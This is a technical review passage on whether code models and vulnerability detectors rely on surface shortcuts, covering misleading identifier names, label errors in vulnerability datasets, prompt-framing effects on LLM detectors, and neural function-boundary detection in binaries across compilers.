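Response times are better evidence that names misled some students. On most versions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, but with misleading names they were slower. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that quick readers trusted the names while slower readers traced the values. They did not report whether the wrong answers matched what the names implied, which would have been a more direct test.

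### The same tasks given to models

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* repeats the experiment with seven open models. Each model answered every version of every function 25 times, under 21 prompts, so each percentage for a model covers 500 answers. The last column gives the rank correlation between each model's accuracy across tasks and the students' (1 means the same order of difficulty, 0 means no relation).

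| Model or group | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Both | Correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini (reasoning) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
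| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama 7B (code) | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (code) | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 | |
| Least experienced | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 23.1 | |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 33.3 | |
| Most experienced | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 | |

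None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and five of them scored below 24% on every version. If a model gets only 5% of the original programs right, its score cannot fall much when the names change, so only DeepSeek-R1 and SmolLM3 are useful for measuring the effect of renaming. Misleading names lowered their scores by 12 and 11 points, while meaningless names had almost no effect.

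In contrast, the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40.48% on original code (17 of 42 answers correct) to 55.56% with misleading names (15 of 27). The paper takes this as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on structure. But a 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 39, and these "experts" were undergraduates who had rated their own experience.

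The results look quite different when the two languages are separated:

| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript: students | 43 | 21 | 26 | 26 | 16 |
| JavaScript: DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 45 | 46 |
| JavaScript: SmolLM3 | 40 | 45 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Python: students | 38 | 53 | 50 | 43 | 48 |
| Python: DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
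| Python: SmolLM3 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 48 | 36 |

In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the scores of the students and both models by between 13 and 20 points. Meaningless names lowered the students' scores at least as much but did not lower the models' scores. The models apparently did not need meaningful names but made mistakes when the names were false. Shen and colleagues found the same kind of misdirection in larger models. The students' scores seem to have fallen mainly because the helpful names were gone. However, there were only ten JavaScript functions, so a few unusual ones could produce this contrast.

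In Python, the students did better after renaming, though the gain was small and could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names encouraged careless assumptions. In one case, students who saw the original names gave the right words but forgot that the function returns them as a list.

The models' averages include results from prompts that limited how much they could write, and the reasoning models' scores fell sharply under tight limits. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% on original code (14 of 20 functions) and 55% with misleading names (11 of 20). Flattened code also became harder as the number of blocks grew. In Python, all seven models' accuracy fell slightly with each additional state.

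### Shared difficulty

The four reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, while the other three models showed no significant relation. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this pattern, since Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation and one of the lowest scores. The pattern also doesn't depend on the students' experience, because the reasoning models matched all three groups of students about equally well.

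Similar difficulty rankings are only weak evidence that programmers and models use the same method. A function with many steps gives any reader more chances to make a mistake, and a function that returns true or false is easier to guess. The human results are also noisy, because 600 answers across 100 program versions is about six per version.

The paper also measured the length of the models' reasoning as a sign of effort, using nine small models and 50 other problems, again in five versions. The models wrote longer reasoning on problems they tended to get wrong (the rank correlation between accuracy and length was −0.52). Among correct answers, the average length rose about 7%, from 911 tokens on original code to 976 on flattened code. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment took about 140 seconds on original code and about a minute longer on every other version.

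The models' correct answers were no longer when the code had misleading names than when it had meaningless ones. So there is no sign that the models overcame misleading names by reasoning for longer, as the slower students may have done.

The paper also looked for confident errors, wrong answers to which a model gave an unusually high probability for that model. Compared with meaningless names, misleading names lowered the models' confidence in their wrong answers on 26 of the 50 problems and raised it on 24, so they had no consistent effect. Confident errors were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model was unusually uncertain while writing names. In those cases, they made up 10% of answers, compared with 5% when both measures were low, and accuracy was 21% instead of 32%. But the 10% represents only eight of 80 answers.

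### False names in reconstructed code

Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, also kept false names when asked to restore two obfuscated JavaScript programs in Guzmán Lorenzo's case study. One program arranges a network of points as if they pushed each other apart, and the other finds a path around obstacles. The study covers 192 runs under 50 conditions, all but nine of them on Opus 4.6.

After a plain request, the model kept the false names in all eight runs on the first program and all five on the second. For example, it still called the strength of the force that pushes points apart `attraction`. In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, it gave a correct description alongside the false names. Prompts asking it to check the names failed in all nine runs, although it spent longer on them. When asked for a fresh implementation, it used `attraction` in only one of five runs on the first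 program and used no false names in five runs on the second.

A script checked four parts of each algorithm and its main numerical settings, and found them all intact in every run it compared, whether the names were false or correct. The script did not test the whole program, but its results make it unlikely that a misreading of the code explains the names. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong predictions, by contrast, the model's account of what the program does was wrong.

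The study has no human comparison. A programmer asked to restore someone else's code might also keep an odd name and explain it in a comment. But decompiled binaries usually contain no original names to keep.

### What matching people would show

Misleading cues also reduced the accuracy of many of the programmers in these studies, so a model's loss of accuracy on such cues does not by itself show that it lacks understanding. Research on beacons describes people testing their first impressions as well as forming them, which is a reason to examine how a reader recovers from a false cue.

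Matching the students' scores would not show much, however, because the students got six in ten of the original programs wrong. They also worked under a time limit and without the usual means of checking a hypothesis, whereas a professional who distrusts a name can run the function. A fairer comparison would let both people and models run code, and would record whether they notice that a name is false and correct their answer.

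The JavaScript results suggest that similar scores can also have different causes, and a model doesn't need to make human mistakes to understand a program. Phi-4 Mini came closest to matching the students' order of difficulty, but its average score across all prompts was no higher than 6% on any version of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect score in Spiess and colleagues' renaming test is better evidence of understanding, although it is much less like the students' performance.

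## Dataset audits: what vulnerability detectors are scored on

Suneja et al. and Pintore et al. tested vulnerability detectors that scored well without relying much on the flawed lines. The datasets behind such scores help explain how. Checking hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take far too long, so researchers usually label them using the history of open-source projects. They look for commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a security flaw, then label every function changed by such a commit as vulnerable in its earlier form and other functions as safe.

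*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) describes how the Devign dataset was labelled. Its creators searched the commits of two projects, the video tool FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, for security-related keywords. A team of four security researchers then spent 600 working hours deciding which of these commits fixed a vulnerability. Functions from the commits that did became the vulnerable class, and functions from the remaining commits became the safe class.

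### Labels taken from a fix

A fix often changes functions that never contained the flaw. Suppose a function `fill` writes past the end of a buffer, and the fix adds a parameter for the buffer's length. Every function that calls `fill` must now pass the length. If ten functions call it, the dataset gains eleven functions labelled vulnerable, only one of which had the flaw.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how common wrong labels are. Two of them spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, a collection from 2023. Only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul contained a vulnerability. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 66% of the wrong labels came from knock-on changes like those in the example. Others came from unrelated edits, such as deleting whitespace,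 and more than half of the errors in Devign came from commits that had not fixed a vulnerability. The two researchers initially disagreed on 18% of the functions, so the exact counts are uncertain.

### What a single function can reveal

Even a correct label may be impossible to determine from the function alone. Risse and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on machine-learning vulnerability detection, published in leading security and software-engineering venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to judge a single function without its surrounding code.

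One function in DiverseVul divides by its argument `num_splits`, so it crashes if the argument is zero. Whether that can happen depends on its callers, which may all check the value first. Judging whether a function was vulnerable required information from outside it for all 151 confirmed vulnerable functions, usually what another function does or which values an argument can take.

None of the 151 flaws was self-contained, so the share of self-contained flaws in these datasets is probably below about 2%. This result is partly due to a convention the researchers used. If a check in either the function or its caller would have prevented the flaw, they counted only the called function as vulnerable, and such a function depends on its callers by definition.

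They also took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, came up with a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. This is weaker evidence, because an invented caller can pass values that no real caller would.

A detector can be useful without being certain. For example, it can rate a function that divides by an unchecked argument as riskier than one that checks the argument first. But when the code leaves so much doubt about whether a function is vulnerable, any incidental feature that correlates with the label can improve a prediction. Such a feature fits Tanaka and colleagues' definition of a shortcut.

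### Project style and function size

In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) trace such correlations to differences between projects in layout, naming and how they divide work between functions. If one project contributes a larger share of vulnerable functions than another, its coding style becomes correlated with vulnerability.

Imgrund and colleagues give the example of a function from the source code of the programming language PHP, which LineVul correctly flagged. The flaw is that the code converts a value to a number without checking its type, but LineVul gave the most weight to a line that fills a small matrix with zeros. The tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}` from that line occur together in 198 vulnerable training functions and only 67 safe ones, although safe functions are more than ten times as common in the dataset. When the researchers wrote the function's numbers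 in an odd but equivalent form and adjusted its layout, LineVul labelled it safe.

The size and complexity of a function also help predict its label. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 simple counts from the functions in PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset with stricter labelling. The counts included loops, `goto` statements, pointer uses and parse-tree nodes. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.203, compared with 0.207 for UniXcoder, the best of the five code models they tested. A classifier using only one count reached more than 90% of that performance.

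A large or complicated function has more places for a mistake, so these counts are a reasonable sign of risk, but they can't show whether a function has a flaw or where it is. Weissberg and colleagues also found that when they changed the value of a metric, the best models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. This is evidence about the models as well as the dataset.

### Predicting labels from word counts

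Risse and colleagues tested how far a detector could get without any information about a program's structure. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on nothing but the number of times each word occurs in a function. These two fragments have identical word counts:

```
free(buf); send(buf);
send(buf); free(buf);
```

Two pieces of code can have identical word counts even though only one of them uses memory after releasing it, which is a serious flaw. A classifier given only word counts cannot tell them apart. Word counts do include the names of library functions such as `memcpy`, and they reflect any names and habits peculiar to a project.

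The table compares the results with the best published models. The two rows marked "calculated" follow from the shares in the first two rows if those shares also hold for the test functions.

| | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions labelled vulnerable | 4.5% | 47.9% | 5.4% |
| Share of those labels that are right | 39% | 47% | 65% |
| F1 from flagging every function (calculated) | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
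| Highest F1 from flagging only real flaws (calculated) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| F1 from word counts | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| F1 of the best published model | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, word counts came within 0.10 of the best model. On Devign, the F1 scores mean little, because a detector that flagged every function would beat the word counts and do slightly better than a perfect detector. Accuracy is more informative there. Word counts reached 63% and the best model 68%, while labelling every function safe would give about 52%.

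The exception is DiverseVul, where a classifier using only word counts did hardly better than flagging everything, and the best model scored more than four times as high. That model must have used something that word counts leave out, which could be the program's behaviour or a subtler surface pattern.

Risse and colleagues showed that it is possible to get a high score by exploiting these datasets, but they acknowledge that they did not prove the leading detectors do so. Elsewhere in the paper, they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the high scores, which is more than this experiment can establish.

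The label errors do allow one further inference about BigVul. A detector that flagged only real flaws would find at most 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable. Even with perfect precision, its F1 score would be

2 × 1 × 0.39 / (1 + 0.39) ≈ 0.56

The best model scored 0.96, so it must have agreed with many of the wrong labels. It may have learned what functions in security-related commits tend to look like, or memorised near-copies that appear in both the training and the test data, but the calculation doesn't show which. The calculation also depends on a sample of 100 functions, but even if half of the labels were right, a model that agreed with none of the wrong ones could score at most 0.67.

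### New layouts and unseen projects

Researchers have to change a model's input to find out what it relies on. Imgrund and colleagues trained CodeT5+ and LineVul on BigVul, then reformatted the test functions in the Chromium browser's code style, which mainly changes spacing and line breaks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable functions and on safe ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

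Reformatting the code in a common style lowered CodeT5+'s score from 94.6% to 59.2% and LineVul's from 93.1% to 58.8%. Three other common styles had almost the same effect. ReVeal, an older network that takes a graph of the program's structure as input, scored only 63.6% but lost nothing when the layout changed. Part of the two transformers' drop may have come from the unfamiliar layout rather than from a learned link between layout and vulnerability. Either way, about four-fifths of their margin over guessing depended on the code's layout.

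Such models also transferred poorly between projects. On a separate dataset of vulnerabilities from Chromium and the Debian operating system, LineVul's balanced accuracy was 50%. A version trained on uniformly formatted code reached 64%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both transformers had fewer than 250 million parameters and learned the task from a single dataset. They do show that a score above 90% was weak evidence of good performance on other code.

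### Vulnerable functions and their patched versions

A vulnerable function and its patched version come from the same project and usually share most of their names and layout, so project style barely helps a detector tell them apart. Risse and Böhme paired about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign with their patched versions. They used these pairs to test six transformers trained on the original Devign data. A detector that gave the same answer for both functions in every pair would score 50%.

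| Model | Ordinary Devign test | Vulnerable and patched pairs | Pairs, after training on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% |

Risse and Böhme conclude that the models can't distinguish vulnerable functions from their patches, but three of the models scored below 50%, which means they flagged the patched versions more often than the vulnerable ones. Reversing all of CodeBERT's answers would have given 71%, so it did respond to the difference between the versions, but in the wrong direction. A model that treats long or complicated functions as risky could make this mistake, because patches often add code.

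Wrong labels also limit the score any detector could reach. If only 47% of the pairs involve a real flaw, as the later audit of Devign suggests, both versions are safe in the other 53%. A perfect detector would then match both labels in every real pair and one of the two labels in each remaining pair, for a score of about 74%. The models' average was still far below that, even after they had trained on pairs.

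The same study tested edits that leave a function's behaviour unchanged. Renaming the function or its parameters lowered these detectors' scores by about one percentage point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered scores by up to 10.6 points, and adding a call to a new function that had no effect lowered them by up to 18.1. A detector that passes a renaming test can therefore still depend on other surface patterns.

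### Edits that remove the flaw

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, used smaller edits than most real patches. They worked with SARD, a collection of test programs maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which comments mark each flaw and its repair. In one program, the code reserves 10 bytes and then copies ten whole numbers into them:

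```
data = (int *)ALLOCA(10);
memcpy(data, source, 10*sizeof(int));
```

An integer usually takes four bytes, so copying ten integers writes 40 bytes into a 10-byte space. The flaw remains if the program reserves 9 bytes instead of 10, or copies 41 bytes instead of 40. Reserving 40 bytes or copying only 10 removes it. A detector that tracks the two sizes should change its output only when the flaw is gone.

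Das and colleagues automated such edits for ten kinds of flaw and tested five detectors trained on SARD. On average, about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed a detector's verdict, but about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw left the verdict at "vulnerable". The table gives, for six of the ten kinds, the percentage of flaw-removing edits after which each detector correctly changed its verdict. DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA process graphs of the program, while LineVul and SySeVR process tokens.

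| Flaw removed | DeepWukong | ReVeal | DeepDFA | LineVul | SySeVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong buffer size | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-by-one error | 5 | 20 | 49 | 0 | 21 |
| Memory released twice | 0 | 31 | 17 | 0 | 92 |
| Memory used after release | 1 | 36 | 12 | 0 | 44 |
| Risky call that reads data | 100 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Risky call that writes data | 44 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

The 2% figure does not establish robustness, because a detector that never changed its answer would do even better on that measure, and LineVul behaved this way. SySeVR's 92% for memory released twice is less impressive given that it changed its verdict after 36% of the edits that kept that flaw. DeepWukong and SySeVR may have scored perfectly on calls to risky reading functions because they had learned to look for the names of those functions.

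SARD contains many artificial programs, so the detectors may have learned regularities that real projects lack. Das and colleagues found one such regularity in 326 files, where the repair consists of adding a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. When they inserted a similar line, `if(0==1) return;`, at the start of every function, the flaws remained, but recall fell by 29 percentage points for DeepWukong and 21 for ReVeal. Both detectors had apparently learned to treat an impossible condition as a sign of a repair. The inserted line also affected ReVeal on Devign's real code.

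In this experiment, replacing identifiers with neutral symbols also lowered LineVul's precision by 68 points, a much larger drop than renaming caused for the detectors trained on Devign. The same type of model can learn different shortcuts from different datasets.

### Cleaner and paired benchmarks

PrimeVul corrects several faults in the older datasets. According to Weissberg and colleagues, it combines four earlier collections, removes duplicates, filters out unsuitable commits and separates the training and test data by date. It has about 224,500 functions from 755 projects, of which 6,062 are vulnerable. LineVul's F1 score was 0.91 on BigVul in Pintore and colleagues' tests and 0.18 on PrimeVul. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which explains some of the drop, but the drop is large enough to suggest that much of the BigVul score depended on that dataset's peculiarities.

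PrimeVul also includes pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the dataset, concludes from tests on the pairs that models decide mainly by textual similarity. It also says that whether a single function is vulnerable may be "an impossible question", a problem that better labels don't solve.

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) uses this point to defend language models, arguing that they seem unreliable and insensitive to patches because researchers test them without the surrounding code. Its benchmark, CORRECT, supplies relevant context for 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched programs. The argument is sound when the answer depends on the missing code, since failing such a question isn't evidence about a model's understanding. But missing context doesn't explain why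 some models changed their predictions after reformatting, because the same context was missing before and after.

Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 language models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of test cases for security tools. Two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, had F1 scores above 0.83. Several other models found most of the flaws but raised many false alarms, and renaming identifiers caused errors in some models. GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 0.053 in Weissberg and colleagues' test on PrimeVul, where random guessing scored 0.044. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 263 studies, notes that researchers often use their own datasets, metrics and data splits. Rising published scores are therefore a poor guide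 to progress.

### The same code with a different prompt

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight language models on 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and their 435 harmless counterparts. They left the code unchanged and varied what the prompt said about it:

- the author was either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer
- the prompt mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the danger of missing a flaw
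- an earlier automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable

The table shows how many percentage points each detection rate rose when the alarming version of the prompt replaced the reassuring one. In each cell, the first number is for vulnerable functions (recall) and the second is for harmless ones (false alarms).

| Model | Author | Stated consequence | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
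| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 / 12.6 | 36.3 / 30.6 | 9.2 / 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 / 18.4 | 35.0 / 36.8 | 40.9 / 44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 / 16.1 | 19.8 / 23.1 | 25.4 / 20.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 / 23.5 | 25.5 / 29.9 | 27.7 / 24.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 / 25.1 | 29.7 / 27.3 | −9.4 / −13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | 21.5 / 21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | 13.6 / 18.7 | 28.1 / 32.4 |
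| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 / 3.4 | 19.9 / 20.6 | 4.3 / 5.3 |

The two numbers in each cell are nearly always close together. The alarming prompts made most models more likely to flag any function, but no better at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. In two of the three tests, GPT-5.2 instead flagged less code when the prompt was more alarming.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake here. It makes sense to flag fewer functions when a prompt stresses the harm of false alarms, and an earlier analysis is evidence, even if it is sometimes wrong. The precision figures are more damaging, since they stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in the tests that varied the author. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging them at random would give 0.50.

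The author also affected recall more for flaws that require some reasoning about the program's state (a shift of 17 points on average) than for flaws with a recognisable pattern (9 points). Shahriar and colleagues put division by zero and memory used after release in the first group, and writing past the end of a buffer in the second. The author seems to have influenced the models more when they had no familiar pattern to match.

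The weakness that Risse and Böhme found in 2023 was still present on isolated functions in 2026, in models that are far larger and trained differently. In the newer study, Shahriar and colleagues allowed only ten words of explanation, which may have restricted the models' reasoning, and they asked about each function separately and without its context. A fairer test would show a model both versions of a function and ask which one is vulnerable, much as Shen and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions. An added length check would then be visible as a difference, and a general tendency to flag code wouldn't affect the score. Language models have also found previously unknown flaws in software as large as the Firefox browser, so their near-chance precision on isolated functions is a poor measure of what they can do with a whole project.

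## Unfamiliar compilers: finding functions in machine code

Stripping a binary removes its names, so a model can't use them as a shortcut. It can still use patterns left by the compiler, which tends to begin and end functions in the same few ways. Recompiling a program with another compiler or other settings changes these patterns without changing what the program does, much as renaming changes the names in source code. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in function boundary detection, which means finding where each function starts and ends. Analysts usually work through a binary one function at a time, so later steps depend on finding these boundaries correctly.

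### Prologues and epilogues

Most functions open with a prologue, which saves values that the caller will need again and reserves space on the stack, the memory for a function's temporary data. An epilogue reverses these steps before the function returns:

```
push rbp        ; save the caller's frame pointer
mov  rbp, rsp   ; set a new one
sub  rsp, 40    ; reserve 40 bytes
...             ; the function's own work
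add  rsp, 40    ; release them
pop  rbp        ; restore the frame pointer
ret             ; return to the caller
```

The processor does not require any of this at the start of a function, so an optimising compiler leaves out what it can. Security options add instructions. One places a secret value on the stack and checks it before the function returns, to detect overwriting. Another, control-flow protection, can mark the start of functions that the program may call through a computed address.

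A prologue is therefore a surface pattern that usually accompanies a function start. A call to an address from elsewhere in the program is better evidence that a function starts there, but when the program computes the address as it runs, the call instruction doesn't show where it leads. Disassemblers with hand-written rules, such as the commercial tool IDA Pro, follow the calls they can resolve and also search for known patterns. They miss a function if they can't resolve any call to it and it doesn't match a known pattern.

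### XDA: a transformer over raw bytes

Pei, Guan and colleagues (2020) designed *XDA*, the transformer introduced earlier, to replace such rules with learned ones. Pretraining replaces a random 20% of the bytes, half with a blank and half with random bytes, and the model learns to restore the originals. It then trains on labelled binaries to mark function boundaries.

The network has twelve attention layers. In each layer, every byte i gets a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all calculated from the list of numbers that represents the byte and its position. The weight that byte i gives to byte j is

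sᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The layer adds up the values vⱼ with these weights to update the list for byte i.

Pei and colleagues fine-tuned XDA on 10% of the binaries in each of their datasets and tested it on the rest. Its average F1 score was 99.0%, compared with 81.8% for IDA Pro and 78.1% for an older recurrent network. When they raised the share of test sequences that also appeared in the training data from 20% to 80%, the recurrent network's score rose from 70.1% to 96.5%, which suggests that it had mostly memorised boundary patterns. XDA scored at least 99.1% throughout.

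They concluded that pretraining had taught XDA the semantics of machine code. In one test, they hid the four bytes of an instruction that reserves 40 bytes of stack space, and XDA restored all four with 99% confidence. It attended mainly to the rest of the prologue and to the later instruction that releases the same 40 bytes. This dependency between distant parts of a function is real and useful for finding boundaries, but a model can learn to copy the number from one instruction to the other without working out anything else about the function. The test is therefore weak evidence of semantics in the sense used here.

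XDA also kept an F1 score of at least 98.5% when Pei and colleagues fine-tuned it at one optimisation level and tested it at another. The recurrent network's score fell as low as 2.8%. However, only the labelled data for fine-tuning came from a single level. XDA's pretraining data included binaries from all the optimisation levels, so XDA had already processed code much like the test code.

### DeepDi: a graph of possible instructions

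Yu, Qu and colleagues (2022) built more knowledge of the processor into DeepDi. Instructions on ordinary PC processors vary in length, and the bytes don't mark where each one begins, so DeepDi starts by decoding an instruction from every byte position. This produces all the real instructions along with many false ones.

In the paper's example, decoding from position 0 gives a three-byte comparison. Decoding from position 1, inside that comparison, gives `cli`, which switches off interrupts. Both are legal instructions, but a normal program wouldn't contain both. Decoding from position 3 gives a conditional jump, after which the program continues at position 5 or 7.

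DeepDi turns these candidates into a graph. A forward edge links an instruction to any that could run next, a backward edge runs the other way, and an overlap edge links candidates that share bytes. Each candidate starts with a list of numbers h that describes it and the two instructions after it. DeepDi then updates the list from its neighbours:

hᵢ′ = ReLU(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ (1/|Nᵢʳ|) Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ)

Here r is the type of edge, Nᵢʳ is the set of neighbours j that edges of this type connect to i, the W's are learned tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because each type of edge has its own weights, a probable instruction can raise the probability of its successor and lower that of an overlapping candidate. After two rounds, DeepDi classifies each candidate as real or not.

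DeepDi finds the starts of functions, but not their ends, in a separate stage. It accepts the target of any direct call as a function start. Among the remaining instructions, it rules out those that the program reaches by continuing from the previous instruction or by a conditional jump. A small network then judges each remaining candidate from the candidate itself and the three instructions on either side. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss functions with unfamiliar prologues, although direct calls reveal many of them.

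The whole system has about 50,000 trainable numbers, compared with 87 million in XDA.

### New programs and new compilers

Yu and colleagues ran two tests that help separate the effect of an unfamiliar program from that of an unfamiliar compiler. In the first, they trained both systems on Linux programs compiled with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and tested them on Windows programs compiled with Microsoft's compiler. They repeated the training at each of GCC's four optimisation levels. The table gives the lowest and highest share of function starts that each system found.

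| Microsoft setting | DeepDi | XDA |
|---|---|---|
| Od (no optimisation) | 21.0–60.5% | 0.1–0.5% |
| O1 | 38.4–76.8% | 0.7–3.8% |
| O2 | 26.2–72.1% | 0.03–2.9% |
| Ox | 26.0–71.9% | 0.6–3.9% |

The second test used binaries from ten programs that neither system had seen, after both had trained on binaries from GCC and Microsoft's compiler. XDA found at least 90.9% of the function starts in every case, and DeepDi at least 77.1%. Thus new programs were a much smaller problem than a new compiler, although the first test also changed the operating system.

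With the new compiler, DeepDi's first stage still found about 97% or more of the real instructions, but its second stage became much worse at detecting functions. One reason may be that the processor fixes the rules for decoding instructions, whereas each compiler has its own conventions for starting a function. The second stage also has only a few neighbouring instructions to work with. XDA lost accuracy on both tasks and found less than half of the instructions.

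### Thirteen compilers

Bundt and colleagues tested the two systems on a much wider range of binaries in 2023. Their results are now history, since both systems are small by current standards and have successors. They compiled dozens of free software packages with seven versions of GCC and six of Clang, another free compiler, under a variety of settings. These are the average F1 scores per binary, with overall precision and recall below (standard deviations in brackets):

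| Binaries | IDA Pro | XDA | DeepDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.908 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Optimised for size | 0.851 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| No copying of functions into callers | 0.909 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| Able to run at any memory address | 0.954 | 0.978 | 0.946 |
| Obfuscated | 0.909 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| Control-flow protection | 0.880 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Overall F1 | 0.907 (0.092) | 0.969 (0.044) | 0.951 (0.041) |
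| Overall precision | 1.000 (0.002) | 0.982 (0.040) | 0.976 (0.042) |
| Overall recall | 0.843 (0.145) | 0.959 (0.062) | 0.931 (0.058) |

The neural systems scored better on average. IDA Pro was almost always right when it reported a function, but it missed many, and in the worst binaries it found fewer than 40%. The neural systems' precision varied much more between binaries than IDA Pro's, but their recall and F1 scores varied less. An analyst who can tolerate missed functions but not false ones might still reasonably prefer IDA Pro.

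The XDA model in this comparison had trained on separate binaries from the same 13 compilers. Its scores therefore mostly show how well it handles new settings, and they don't contradict its near-total failure on Microsoft's compiler in Yu and colleagues' test.

### One instruction, 3,000 false detections

DeepDi reported more than 3,000 nonexistent functions in a build of the calendar program gcal, all because of one repeated instruction, `sub rsp, 8`. The instruction moves the stack pointer by eight bytes, a common way to reserve space in a function's prologue.

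Here the instruction instead kept the stack aligned for a call to `fprintf`, a printing function that accepts any number of arguments. On Linux, a function call passes its first six integer or pointer arguments in registers and any others on the stack, which the compiler must keep aligned to a multiple of 16 bytes. This call had more than six arguments. A seventh argument takes up eight bytes, so the compiler first moved the stack pointer by another eight.

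DeepDi's rules make an instruction in the middle of a function a candidate only if it follows something like a call. These adjustments therefore probably came straight after earlier calls, where a new function could begin. The second stage then had to recognise from a few instructions that the program was preparing arguments. Another build of gcal has 1,104 functions. If this build had the same number, 3,000 false detections would mean a precision of at most 27%, even if DeepDi found every real function.

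Bundt and colleagues think DeepDi's training data contained no examples of this use of the instruction. The error looks like a shortcut, but a system trained on many such calls might have learned the difference from the same seven instructions.

### Retraining on more compilers

Bundt and colleagues could retrain XDA, though not DeepDi, for which they had only a finished program. They gave it progressively more varied training data and tested each version on the binaries with control-flow protection:

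| Training data | Files | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One version of GCC | 772 | 0.855 |
| Four versions of Clang | 3,088 | 0.575 |
| Five versions of GCC | 3,860 | 0.857 |
| All nine compilers above | 6,948 | 0.865 |
| All nine, plus two newer versions of Clang | 6,988 | 0.852 |
| All nine, plus two newer versions of GCC | 6,988 | 0.913 |
| All nine, plus all four newer versions | 7,028 | 0.923 |
| The same, plus binaries optimised for size | 7,058 | 0.924 |

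The source of the training data mattered far more than the amount. Adding 3,088 files from four more of the older GCC versions raised the score by 0.002, while adding 40 files from two newer versions raised it by 0.048. The newer files were larger, but they increased the total size by only about 10%. Training on Clang alone gave by far the worst result, even though it used four times as many files as training on the single version of GCC.

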